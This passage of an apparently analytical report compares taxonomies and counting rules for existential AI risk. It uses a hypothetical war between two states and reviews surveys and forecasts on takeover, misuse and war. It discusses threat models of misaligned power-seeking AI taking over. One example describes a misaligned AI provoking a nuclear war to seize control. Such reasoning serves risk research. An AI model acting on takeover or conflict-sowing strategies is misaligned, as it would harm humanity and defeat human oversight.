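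They conclude that it makes little sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, since one can view every risk structurally. Krueger recommends their post as a primer, but also claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. His claim is compatible with theirs if he means that incentives are an especially important cause of most of the risk. Whittlestone and her co-author allow for such a category, but warn that its boundaries would be vague. The co-author later had doubts about classifying risks this way at all. One could call a disaster an accident if it comes mostly from incompetence, misuse if it comes mostly from malice, and structural if it comes mostly from incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

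This seems right about the two-state case. Real governments rarely have only one motive, and A might want both to dominate B and to avoid being dominated. If A attacked 60 percent out of ambition and 40 percent out of fear, reversing the percentages wouldn't make the war a different kind of event. The perspective also applies to both variants, since in either one we can ask whether A would have attacked if its lead had been secure.

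Whittlestone and her co-author also describe "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes. One of their examples, a nuclear war that becomes more likely because AI has exposed each side's launch facilities, is close to the fear variant. They hesitate to call such a war an AI risk because the immediate cause of the harm need not involve AI, though they have no doubt that AI could help cause the war.

### What DeepMind leaves out

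Shah and colleagues treat structural risk as one area among four, and their definition is stricter than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, which concerns the level of risk. They count a harm as structural if changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. After a war in the fear variant, a historian could say that there would have been no war that week without the president who gave the first order. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the war is structural only if someone else would have started it.

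When they discuss structural risks in more detail, they add two conditions, that no human or AI intends the harm and that its causes extend over a long enough period that people could in principle counteract them. The fear variant meets each condition only in part. Each government intends to hurt the other's forces, but neither intends the end of civilization, so the first condition holds for the catastrophe but not for the strike that leads to it. The rivalry might build up over years, leaving plenty of time for a treaty, but a sudden advance in AI could shorten that to weeks, and the war itself might be over in an hour.

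Their closest example is that AI could upset the balance between attack and defense by making deniable attacks easier. They also say that most of the harms Critch and Krueger attribute to failed alignment among many people and many systems would be primarily structural in their terms. Those harms would probably include the war that Critch and Krueger call a misaligned aggregate.

Shah and colleagues define structural risks but leave them outside the scope of their paper. They say that these risks often need solutions tailored to each one, and that an AI developer is badly placed to provide them because such solutions tend to require new norms or institutions. Deciding what counts as a solution may also take a broader political discussion. They expect technical work to help a little, since better alignment methods would give governments more ways to regulate how models behave.

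A paper on technical research can fairly leave out structural risks, because a company can't sign an arms-control treaty on a government's behalf. Leaving them out doesn't imply that they are small. Shah and colleagues call them a much bigger category than mistakes. They leave out mistakes too, but because they think severe harm from mistakes is less likely.

### Where current taxonomies put the war

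*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) divides catastrophes into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It matches each to a kind of cause, which for AI races is environmental or structural. The fear variant of the war belongs under AI races. The conquest variant is harder to place, because the standard example of malicious use is a terrorist with a pathogen, and A's government may not think of itself as anything like a terrorist.

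*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes two dangers that correspond quite closely to the variants. In the first, a group that controls aligned AGI uses it to dominate the world for malevolent ends. In the second, states go to war to keep a rival from getting AGI, because they believe it would bring a decisive strategic advantage. The second danger can arise before anyone has AGI, so it covers only part of the fear variant.

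Some taxonomies group wars with other international problems. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) treats AI's effects on military stability as part of a collective action problem with structural risks, because no single entity seems able to fix the harm by changing its own behavior. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies geopolitical risks as unintentional and second-order. Neither description fits a government that sets out to conquer its neighbor.

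*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of AI governance in Africa, bases "structural safety" on Zwetsloot and Dafoe but uses it to mean longer-term risks that cross borders and that domestic regulation can't handle alone. Both variants would qualify, since a war between states crosses borders whatever its cause. The category helps a government decide what it can do by itself, but it no longer depends on what would happen if one agent changed.

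Most of these works don't discuss the two-state case, so the placements below apply their definitions to it.

| Source | Conquest variant | Fear variant |
|---|---|---|
| Martin | Misuse, under war | Misuse, under war |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, perhaps with structural causes | Structural |
| *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* | Misuse | Structural, though each strike is also a deliberate harmful use |
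| Whittlestone and co-author | Misuse that one can also examine for structural causes | "Non-AI" risk that AI partly causes, if the weapons don't rely on AI |
| Critch and Russell | State weaponization | Diffusion of responsibility, or another type if one looks at each side's AI separately |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Malicious use or AI race | AI race |
| *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* | Structural, though A could have prevented it | Structural |
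| Shah and colleagues | Misuse if the developer objects, otherwise possibly none of the four areas | Mostly structural, and so out of scope |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Catastrophic misuse of aligned AGI | War to keep a rival from getting AGI |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Geopolitical, though the attack is intentional | Geopolitical and unintentional |
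| *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* | Structural | Structural |

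## When the war counts as caused by AI, and what that does to probability estimates

People who agree about everything that happened in a war between A and B can still disagree about whether AI caused it. The disagreement affects estimates of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe, because forecasters first have to decide which disasters to include. Two forecasters who expect the same future can give different numbers if they include different disasters.

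### Four counting rules

Under the narrowest rule, a catastrophe counts only if AI is its proximate cause, meaning the cause closest to the harm. An AI takeover qualifies because AI systems seize control for their own ends. The two-state war usually doesn't, because a government orders the attack. This is clear enough if officers fire the missiles, but if software picks the targets and launches on the president's orders, either the software or the orders could be the proximate cause. Most people would probably say the orders, and the examples below use that interpretation.

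A broader rule counts a catastrophe if AI is a but-for cause, meaning the catastrophe would not have happened without AI. Suppose state B's lead in AI frightens state A into attacking with missiles it has owned for decades. A would not have attacked without B's AI, so the war counts.

The but-for rule has some well-known difficulties. First, "without AI" is ambiguous. It could mean a world that never developed machine learning or one where progress stopped last year, and A might have attacked in the second world but not the first. Second, a war can have a backup cause. If B's AI led A to attack on Monday, but a border clash would have led A to attack on Tuesday anyway, removing the AI only delays the war by a day. Third, the rule doesn't pick out a main cause. The same war also wouldn't have happened without nuclear weapons, or without the rivalry between A and B, so it can be correct to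 call it both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear catastrophe.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about the war or the catastrophe. A and B might fight over a border for reasons unrelated to AI, and A might then release a pathogen that only AI could have designed. AI would then be a but-for cause of humanity losing its future, though not of the war.

Toby Ord's method for measuring risk factors in *The Precipice* avoids having to classify individual wars. It compares the total existential risk when a factor is at its expected level with the total when the factor is at its minimum. Applied to AI, the contribution is

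P(existential catastrophe, with AI as expected) − P(existential catastrophe, with as little AI as possible).

If the chance of an existential war this century is 2 percent with AI and would be 0.5 percent without it, AI adds 1.5 percentage points, or three quarters of the risk. If a war then broke out, it might be impossible to tell whether it would have happened without AI. Similarly, epidemiologists can estimate what share of lung cancers smoking causes, but they can't say which smokers with lung cancer would have stayed healthy if they hadn't smoked.

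Ord's method gives a net figure, so it accounts for catastrophes that AI prevents. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) note in *AI Survival Stories* that sophisticated AI may make humanity less likely to be destroyed by other means. If AI caused 1.5 points of war risk but removed 1 point of pandemic risk, its net contribution would be 0.5 points, though the but-for rule would still count all 1.5.

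The broadest rule counts an existential catastrophe as caused by AI if people could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett used this definition in their 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers. A reader pointed out that, strangely, the definition can attribute a catastrophe to AI even if nobody has built the AI in question. For example, suppose a nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in 2050, and nobody has built AGI by then. The war still counts as a catastrophe due to AI if an aligned AGI would have prevented it.

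The researchers who ran the survey replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. They thought it reasonable to combine catastrophes from too much AI with catastrophes from too little, since humanity could have avoided either by making different decisions about AI. Another reader objected that the two call for opposite remedies, less AI for the first and more for the second. The researchers answered that they were asking what might go wrong, not what to do about it.

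That is a fair defense of the survey, but the avoidability rule is still too broad to be a good definition of AI risk. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to prevent almost any war, pandemic or asteroid impact. Once people could build such a system, nearly every existential catastrophe would count as an AI catastrophe under this rule, and calling it one would convey very little about what had happened.

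Here is how the rules apply to three wars, assuming that each one destroys humanity's future.

| What happens | AI is the proximate cause | AI is a but-for cause | AI adds to the risk | Better use of AI could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's lead in AI frightens A into attacking with old missiles | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A border war starts for other reasons, and A releases a pathogen that only AI could have designed | No | Yes for the catastrophe, no for the war | Yes | Yes |
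| A and B fight a nuclear war unrelated to AI, which an aligned AI that nobody built would have prevented | No | No | No | Yes |

### One forecast, three totals

Some invented figures show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover this century is 6 percent and the chance of an existential war is 2 percent. Of the 2 percentage points for war, 1.5 are for wars that would not occur without AI. The other 0.5 are for wars that would occur even without AI, but that people could have prevented by using AI better. Suppose also that a takeover and an existential war never both occur.

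| Rule | What it includes | AI total | Share that solving alignment removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximate cause | Takeover | 6% | 100% |
| But-for cause | Takeover and wars that depend on AI | 7.5% | 80% |
| Risk factor | Total risk with AI (8%) minus total risk without it (0.5%) | 7.5% | 80% |
| Avoidable | Takeover and all the wars | 8% | 75% |

The last column assumes that solving alignment prevents every takeover and leaves the risk of war unchanged, which may not be true. The but-for rule and Ord's method agree here only because AI doesn't prevent any other catastrophes in the example.

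In every row, solving alignment removes 6 points of risk and leaves 2. But people who agree on how likely each outcome is can still disagree about whether alignment would eliminate existential risk from AI. It would under the proximate-cause rule, but under the avoidability rule a quarter of the risk would remain.

The choice of rule matters more if war is the larger danger. Suppose the risk of takeover is 2 percent and the risk of existential war is 6 percent, of which 4.5 points depend on AI. The total AI risk is then 2 percent if no wars count, 6.5 percent if only wars that depend on AI count, and 8 percent if all existential wars count. If alignment eliminates only the takeover risk, it removes all of the first total, about 31 percent of the second, and 25 percent of the third.

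### When one catastrophe prevents another

Holding the risk of war fixed is a reasonable approximation when all the risks are small. It is less accurate when they are large, because a takeover can happen first and prevent a war. Statisticians call these competing risks. Someone who dies in a car crash at 40 can't die of heart disease at 70, so safer cars lead to more deaths from heart disease even if nobody's heart gets worse.

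Suppose the chance of takeover is 40 percent and the chance of existential war is 6 percent. If takeovers always come first, existential war can happen only in the 60 percent of futures without a takeover. It happens in 6 of those 60, so the risk of existential war without a takeover is 10 percent. If solving alignment removes the takeovers, that 10 percent risk applies to every future. The probability of existential war then rises from 6 to 10 percent, although A and B are no more hostile than before.

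If t is the chance of takeover and h is the chance of war in a future without takeover, the overall chance of war is (1 − t)h. Eliminating the risk of takeover raises this to h. With the smaller figures from the previous example, h is 2/0.94, or about 2.1 percent, so the correction hardly matters.

The size of the effect depends on which danger comes first.

| Timing | War risk before | War risk after removing takeover | Fall in total risk |
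|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover always comes first | 6% | 10% | 36 points |
| Both dangers are present throughout, at constant rates | 6% | 7.7% | 38.3 points |
| War always comes first | 6% | 6% | 40 points |

The table also assumes that futures saved from takeover are no more prone to war than the others. They might be more prone if, for instance, very fast AI progress makes both takeover and war more likely. If the saved futures had a 20 percent risk of war, the overall risk would rise to 14 percent when takeovers come first (60 percent of futures at 10 percent risk, and 40 percent at 20 percent).

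Preventing takeover still reduces the total risk enormously in all of these cases. But the original 6 percent figure understates how dangerous war would be in a world that had solved alignment, because it was estimated for a world where AI takes over before many of the wars can happen.

### The 2021 survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey is one of the few that gave war its own category. They ran it in August 2020, so it is evidence of what specialists thought before most of the progress that shapes current forecasts. They sent it to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organizations, along with some independent researchers, and 75 replied.

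Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and say how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. Three involved misaligned AI. In the first, a single hostile system quickly became capable of dominating the world. In the second, many systems that had learned to seek influence failed catastrophically. In the third, AI pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about. The other options were war, misuse and "other scenarios".

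The survey described the war scenario as "some kind of war between humans, exacerbated by developments in AI" that led to the catastrophe. AI had to be "a significant risk factor", meaning that the catastrophe would not have happened without it. The scenario also required that "the proximate cause of the catastrophe is the deliberate actions of humans", such as using nuclear or AI-enabled weapons.

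The misuse scenario was "Intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors causes an existential catastrophe". It excluded misuse during a war that would not have happened without developments in AI. Both variants of the two-state case therefore belong under the war scenario, provided that AI led to the fighting.

The wordings are confusing because they mix the counting rules. The definition of an AI catastrophe uses avoidability, but the war scenario requires AI to be a but-for cause. The nuclear war of 2050 therefore counts as an AI catastrophe but doesn't seem to fit the war scenario, so a careful respondent might have put it under "other". The border war with an AI-designed pathogen fits two scenarios. It fits the war scenario because there would have been no catastrophe without AI, and it fits the misuse scenario because the war itself would have happened anyway, so the exclusion doesn't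 apply.

The median probabilities for the five named scenarios were between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. Medians don't have to add up to 100; the means were 15 to 18 percent for the named scenarios and 25 percent for "other". Respondents rated war about as likely as any single scenario involving misaligned AI, but there were three of those, and their median total was 50 percent. People tend to give a possibility more weight when a questionnaire splits it into parts, so war might have received more if the survey had listed conquest and preventive war separately.

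Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, and 64 percent of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10 percent or less. Respondents typically rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers acknowledged problems with the survey's design, including overlap between the scenarios, and said they would do many things differently if they ran it again.

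The survey assumed that a catastrophe had happened, so its figure for war is not an estimate of how likely such a war is. The Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports a median of about 10 percent for an AI-related catastrophe, taken from the unpublished paper. Multiplying this by the median for war gives roughly 1 percent. This result is very rough, because the two medians may come from different people, and individual estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent.

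Astral Codex Ten also reports that people working in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse than people in technical fields, perhaps 15 percent against 10. The post calls it surprising that war and misuse didn't rank higher, since people could destroy the world with AI's help before anyone built a superintelligence. This is an argument from competing risks, which the survey report also uses to explain why 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the hostile superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Some may have come to think that another disaster would happen first, not that superintelligence was less dangerous.

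### What published estimates include

Carlsmith estimates only the risk from misaligned systems that seek power. In 2021 he gave his first four premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40 and 65 percent, each conditional on the ones before. These multiply to about 13.5 percent, and the last two premises brought his total down to about 5 percent by 2070. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. He describes estimates based on his premises as lower bounds, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. These additional cases still involve misaligned AI seeking power, so they don't include a war between two states with aligned AI.

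Christiano separated takeover from other disasters in guesses he published in 2023. He put the probability of AI takeover at 22 percent, made up of 15 percent for systems that humans build and 7 percent for later systems that AI builds. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those 20 points, which leaves 9 for other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism.

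Christiano's broadest figure was a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within the same ten years. If that total includes all 9 percentage points for other deaths, 15 points remain for outcomes that are neither takeovers nor mass death. His probability of an AI catastrophe could therefore be 22, 31 or 46 percent, depending on which outcomes are counted. One reader, who had been calling the whole 46 percent "AI risk", asked whether Christiano would object to the name, since he didn't seem to attribute most of that risk to AI itself.

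The 9 points cover more than the two-state war. They include terrorism, and they count deaths during the period of rapid change after powerful AI arrives as well as deaths that result directly from building it, so they could include a war that AI didn't cause. Christiano also used "most humans" to mean more than half, which is short of extinction, although he said he had treated the two as nearly the same for non-takeover deaths. He warned readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent another.

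Surveys of larger groups leave more of this to the respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts. One question was about future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another was about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. The two-state war could count under the first question if AI was a but-for cause, but it doesn't fit the second if both governments stay in control of their systems.

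The median answer was 5 percent for the broader question and 10 percent for the question about control. The broader question should have the higher answer, because any catastrophe that fits the question about control should also fit the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so the respondents weren't necessarily inconsistent, but it would clearly be a mistake to subtract one figure from the other to find the risk of war. According to an AI Impacts summary that DailyAI quotes, medians were at least 5 percent across four differently worded questions, and the share of respondents who gave 10 percent or more varied from about 38 to 51 percent.

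The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent figures, from a survey of experts in May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years, so its figures are not estimates of existential risk. A nuclear war that killed 2 billion people would meet this definition even if civilization recovered, but a permanent tyranny that killed few people would not.

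The survey asked experts to imagine two worlds. In one, progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow world and 10 percent in the rapid one. The median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15 percent in the rapid world. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid world and about 30 percent in the slow world.

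These answers allow a crude version of Ord's comparison. If 2 percent is about 30 percent of the total in the slow world, that total is roughly 7 percent, so rapid progress adds about 8 points. The risk that experts don't attribute to AI is about 5 points in both worlds. They seem to have assigned nearly all of the extra danger to AI, including any extra danger of war. The arithmetic is only suggestive, because the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to another.

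The experts also disagreed about what counts as caused by AI. Some who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others rejected this and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the catastrophe in one place as "directly caused by AI" and elsewhere as "AI-related". A war that began because one state feared another's AI would be AI-related, but many people would hesitate to say that AI directly caused it.

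Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If neither happens, AI's goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail, so the probability of doom is the product of the four chances of failure. If each protection has a 50 percent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, it is about 66 percent.

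They also try less uniform numbers. Someone who thinks alignment is the best hope might give the protections chances of 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent, in the order above, which results in 21.6 percent. Someone who puts more faith in a ban might give 5, 30, 20 and 10 percent, which results in about 48 percent.

The two-state war is hard to place in this calculation. Cappelen and colleagues say that alignment only requires AI to lack the goal of destroying humanity. A's and B's systems lack that goal, so in the calculation alignment works as a protection and humanity survives. If alignment is certain to succeed, the calculated probability of doom is zero, whatever the other numbers are. This result is much like that of the proximate-cause rule.

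But they do include some catastrophes that people cause with AI. They treat misuse by terrorists as one of the main routes to destruction, and they intend "scientific barriers" to rule out AI powerful enough for that too. In a footnote, they allow that in some cases of misuse it is better to say that something other than AI destroyed humanity, especially if the AI only added a little to what an already powerful group could do. Two nuclear-armed governments are already powerful, so whether their war counts would depend partly on how much their AI added to the danger.

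They also suggest a more complicated calculation, which subtracts the probability of destruction by anything other than AI from the total probability of destruction. This doesn't settle whether the war counts as destruction by AI. In the invented example, where the total risk is 8 percent, one could subtract only the 0.5 percentage points from war that would occur anyway, which gives 7.5 percent, or all 2 points from war, which gives 6 percent.

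The published figures differ in more than their treatment of war, so they can't simply be ranked or averaged.

| Estimate | Figure | Period | Whether the two-state war counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | More than 10% | By 2070 | No |
| Christiano, takeover | 22% | Mostly within 10 years of powerful AI | No |
| Christiano, any irreversible failure | 46% | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Yes |
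| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI advances | Median 5% | No fixed date | Probably, if AI is a but-for cause |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, inability to control AI | Median 10% | No fixed date | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | Median 10% | By 2100 | Depends on how directly AI has to cause it |
| Cappelen and colleagues | 6.25% to 66% in the examples above | A few thousand years | Apparently not, if alignment succeeds |

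### Adding AI risk to nuclear risk

Estimating total existential risk by adding a figure for AI to a figure for nuclear war double-counts any war that both figures include. In the invented example, suppose all the existential wars are nuclear. Adding the but-for total for AI (7.5 percent) to the risk of nuclear war (2 percent) gives 9.5 percent. The correct total is 8 percent, because both figures include the 1.5 points of war that depend on AI. With the avoidability rule, the same mistake would give 10 percent.

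The general formula is

P(AI or nuclear) = P(AI) + P(nuclear) − P(both),

where "both" means a single catastrophe that fits both descriptions. The last term is zero under the proximate-cause rule as applied here, so a figure for takeover alone can safely be added to a figure for all nuclear wars.

Adding a narrow estimate for AI to an old estimate for nuclear war can cause the opposite error. Suppose an AI researcher counts only takeovers and estimates 6 percent, while a nuclear expert uses the Cold War record to estimate 0.5 percent, which is the risk of nuclear war without AI. The sum, 6.5 percent, leaves out the wars that AI makes possible, although each expert may assume that the other has included them.

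A misaligned AI could also start a nuclear war deliberately. Carlsmith mentions sowing conflict and mistrust as one way for such a system to weaken human institutions. If it provoked A and B into fighting and took control afterward, an AI researcher might count the event as a takeover and a nuclear expert might count it as a war. The same catastrophe would then appear in two estimates, although this wouldn't be the two-state case, since one of the systems was disloyal.

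The simplest way to avoid these errors is to list the war separately. A forecaster could report 6 percent for takeover without a nuclear war, 1.5 percent for existential wars that depend on AI, and 0.5 percent for those that don't. The forecaster could also say which category includes a war that leads to takeover. Readers who prefer different counting rules could then add up their own totals without counting any war twice.

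## Whether solving alignment would prevent the war

The claim that solving alignment would be enough to avert an AI catastrophe usually rests on an argument like this:

1. If people solve alignment, powerful AI systems will do what their operators want.
2. No operator of a powerful system wants to destroy humanity's future.
3. If AI systems do what their operators want, they won't help to bring about something that no operator wants.
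4. So if people solve alignment, AI won't help to destroy humanity's future.

In the two-state case, the first two premises are true and the third is false. Each government wants safety or dominance, and their AI systems help produce a result neither wanted. The second premise is also open to doubt, since someone who hated humanity might get hold of an obedient system, but the two-state war could happen without such a person.

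A defender of alignment can try to repair the third premise. A capable system trying to do what its government wanted would notice a disaster coming and warn its government. Governments that understood the danger would then find a way to avoid it, probably with their systems' help. If both the warning and the response usually happened, solving alignment would prevent most ruinous wars.

### Dangers that don't need misaligned AI

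Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that alignment by itself removes only one of the five catastrophic risks from AI that they describe. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral damage. They accept that aligned AI might help with the other four risks. The last column below gives examples of how, which are not taken from the paper.

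| Danger | What happens | How aligned AI might help |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Misaligned AGI seeks power and disempowers humanity | It wouldn't seek power against its operators' wishes |
| Misuse of aligned AGI | A group uses AGI to dominate the world for malevolent ends | It could help others to detect the plot |
| Preventive war | A state attacks to keep a rival from getting AGI | It could check that both sides were keeping a treaty |
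| Accumulating disruption | Repeated shocks weaken society until it collapses for good | It could help to repair the damage from each shock |
| Gradual takeover by aligned AI | Competition leads people to hand over decisions until they have lost control | It could tell people how much control they were losing |

Of these catastrophes, only takeover requires the AI to be misaligned; the others could happen even if every frontier system did what its operator wanted. They could also happen at many times. A government might use its first AGI responsibly for years, then misuse a later system or hand it to a worse leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a state that wins the race to AGI can't use its victory as it likes, because it still has to avoid catastrophes that would hurt it too.

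This "many risks" argument shows that alignment doesn't guarantee safety, but not how much danger would remain. If the five risks were independent and each had a 5 percent chance, removing takeover would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe only from about 23 to 19 percent. If takeover instead had a 20 percent chance and the other four had 1 percent each, removing it would lower the total from about 23 to 4 percent. Someone who thinks solving alignment would remove most of the danger can therefore agree that all five risks exist and find the second set of estimates more plausible.

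Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the five dangers rest on substantively different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. This seems less true of misuse and preventive war. Evidence that AGI couldn't give its owner a decisive strategic advantage would make both less likely, although a government that mistakenly believed otherwise might still attack.

### What happens when obedient AI spreads

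Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, gives a more specific reason for pessimism in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because the people in charge of AGI projects tend to like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's, and because he thinks building an AI to follow instructions is probably easier than giving it good values of its own.

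The first group to have such a system could try to stop anyone else from building one, which alignment researchers call a "pivotal act". Herd thinks that if AI progress is fairly slow, the group would have to rely on ordinary methods, such as sabotaging rival projects through their software and then monitoring everyone closely. That might lead to nuclear war. If it failed, or if the group did not dare to try, more and more people would control AGIs that could improve themselves.

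Herd thinks that whoever attacks first at this point probably wins. An owner could tell an AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and use them to become more intelligent and invent new weapons. It could do this underground, or far from Earth if necessary. Other AGIs might protect computer networks very well, but the attacker could develop weapons that didn't depend on those networks. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. Peaceful owners would hope that nobody attacked, but a vicious owner could cause extinction or a permanent dystopia.

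The chance of such an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 0.1 percent chance per year of ordering one, independently of the others. With five owners, the chance of at least one attack within 50 years is about 22 percent. With 100 owners, it is over 99 percent. Aligned AI doesn't change this calculation unless it makes owners less willing to attack or gives the others a good defense.

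Theft could quickly increase the number of owners. *Against racing to AGI* discusses a scale of cybersecurity from 1 to 5, whose highest level can keep out even the best-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the companies could reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. Weak security makes it harder for A to get far enough ahead to conquer B, but also harder to keep the number of owners small.

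The least certain part of Herd's argument is the claim that attack beats defense. He cites Eli Tyre, who reached a similar conclusion by assuming that the decisive weapons would favor the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that they could be developed and used cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds these assumptions reasonable because attackers can choose whichever weapon suits them best. But if the best weapons needed large factories or many tests, other states would have time to notice and respond.

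Herd revised his conclusion after readers commented on the post. He came to think the first owners would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, because letting AGI spread would be so obviously dangerous. He also thought humanity could survive for a while if a few governments controlled all the most powerful systems, as it has survived with nine nuclear powers. He hoped that leaders who talked to a superhuman AGI would grasp the danger, declare a moratorium on further development, and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept the moratorium.

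That revision makes his argument less pessimistic about the two-state case, which has only two owners. It also makes the outcome depend on how leaders respond to warnings from their own AI.

### Whether warnings would be enough

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or system is the cause. Critch attributes the outcomes to processes that continue regardless of who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier than persuading one member.

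In one of the stories, "Flash War", two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. The systems retaliate automatically in one version, while in the other, people watch the screens and have orders to retaliate. In both, a malfunction in one system leads to a war that kills everyone. Critch accepts that better detection systems would make this less likely, but he thinks the policy of answering threats with threats is also an essential cause. He expects slower wars to leave more time for peacemaking, but thinks they could still end in extinction if each side kept reluctantly building more killer robots.

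Most of the discussion that followed concerned a different story, in which automated companies trade with each other until they use up resources that humans need. Christiano objected that the companies' AI systems didn't seem to be aligned with their owners. If a company's AI chief executive was aligned with its board, he asked, why wouldn't it tell the directors where things were heading and seek their help in avoiding a disaster? He thought that if the danger was war between rival blocs, people should discuss the treaties that humans, or aligned AI systems acting for them, would try to arrange.

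Critch replied that the directors might have stopped meeting with their AI because the meetings slowed the company down. The AI could warn them that its decisions would follow their wishes less closely without the meetings, and they might tell it to carry on anyway. Every board would prefer that all the companies slowed down, but none would want to slow down alone. A government could make the same choice about its military AI if it thought that consulting with the AI would make it lose a war.

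Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed accounts of how superhuman AI might develop, applied Christiano's argument to governments. If A's and B's systems were aligned well enough not to lie about the danger, they would tell leaders that a conflict could kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. Governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much smaller threats, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Only a handful of powers would have to agree, and they could slow down considerably and still stay ahead of everyone else.

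Shulman emphasized that this didn't require leaders to care about humanity as a whole. Avoiding imminent annihilation is more like avoiding nuclear war, where leaders would be saving their own lives, than like cutting carbon emissions, where most countries would benefit but each is tempted to leave the cost to others. He thought the situation could change if AI allowed small companies or countries to match the great powers before the great powers could stop them.

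Critch was less confident. He put the chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology this century until humanity went extinct at 10 percent or more. He put the chance of a single AI system taking over the world at about 3 percent at most. Shulman replied that the United States and China "might well wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks" even with aligned advisers, but probably wouldn't. He still expected reasonably good alignment between each AI and its operator to remove a large majority of the risk.

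Another commenter then described a version of "Flash War" in which everyone tries to do what is best for their own side and nobody knowingly takes a huge risk. Leaders see that their AI is excellent at many things and wrongly assume that it is also excellent at military bargaining. The AI openly recommends automatic threats and sincerely argues that they won't lead to catastrophe. Both sides make such threats, something triggers them, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to stop it.

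Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to systems that were so bad at foreseeing disaster. An AI powerful enough to run a nuclear arsenal should also be able to forecast that its threats might end in catastrophe. Its forecasts could be wrong in a particular case, but they should be roughly right on average. The other commenter was less sure that leaders would recognize the limits of their systems, and pointed out that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Leaders might also be able to take back control during a war but decide not to, because they thought doing so would put them at a disadvantage.

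Shulman's argument is strongest for wars that happen because nobody understood the danger, and it is fairly strong for wars that would almost certainly ruin the side that starts them. It is weaker for the president from earlier in the report, who hears that a strike has a 5 percent chance of ending civilization and orders it anyway. Better forecasts might even make him more willing to attack. If he feared a 20 percent chance of ruin and his AI convinced him that the true chance was 5 percent, he would lose his main reason to wait.

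Leaders might also ignore advice from AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman discussed how credible AI advisers could have helped the world to avoid COVID-19. This example is more encouraging if governments failed mainly because they didn't know what to do than if they ignored good advice. AI advisers with a long record of accurate forecasts would be harder to dismiss than most human experts, but a leader could still prefer a system that agreed with him.

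### A good adviser can recommend a bad race

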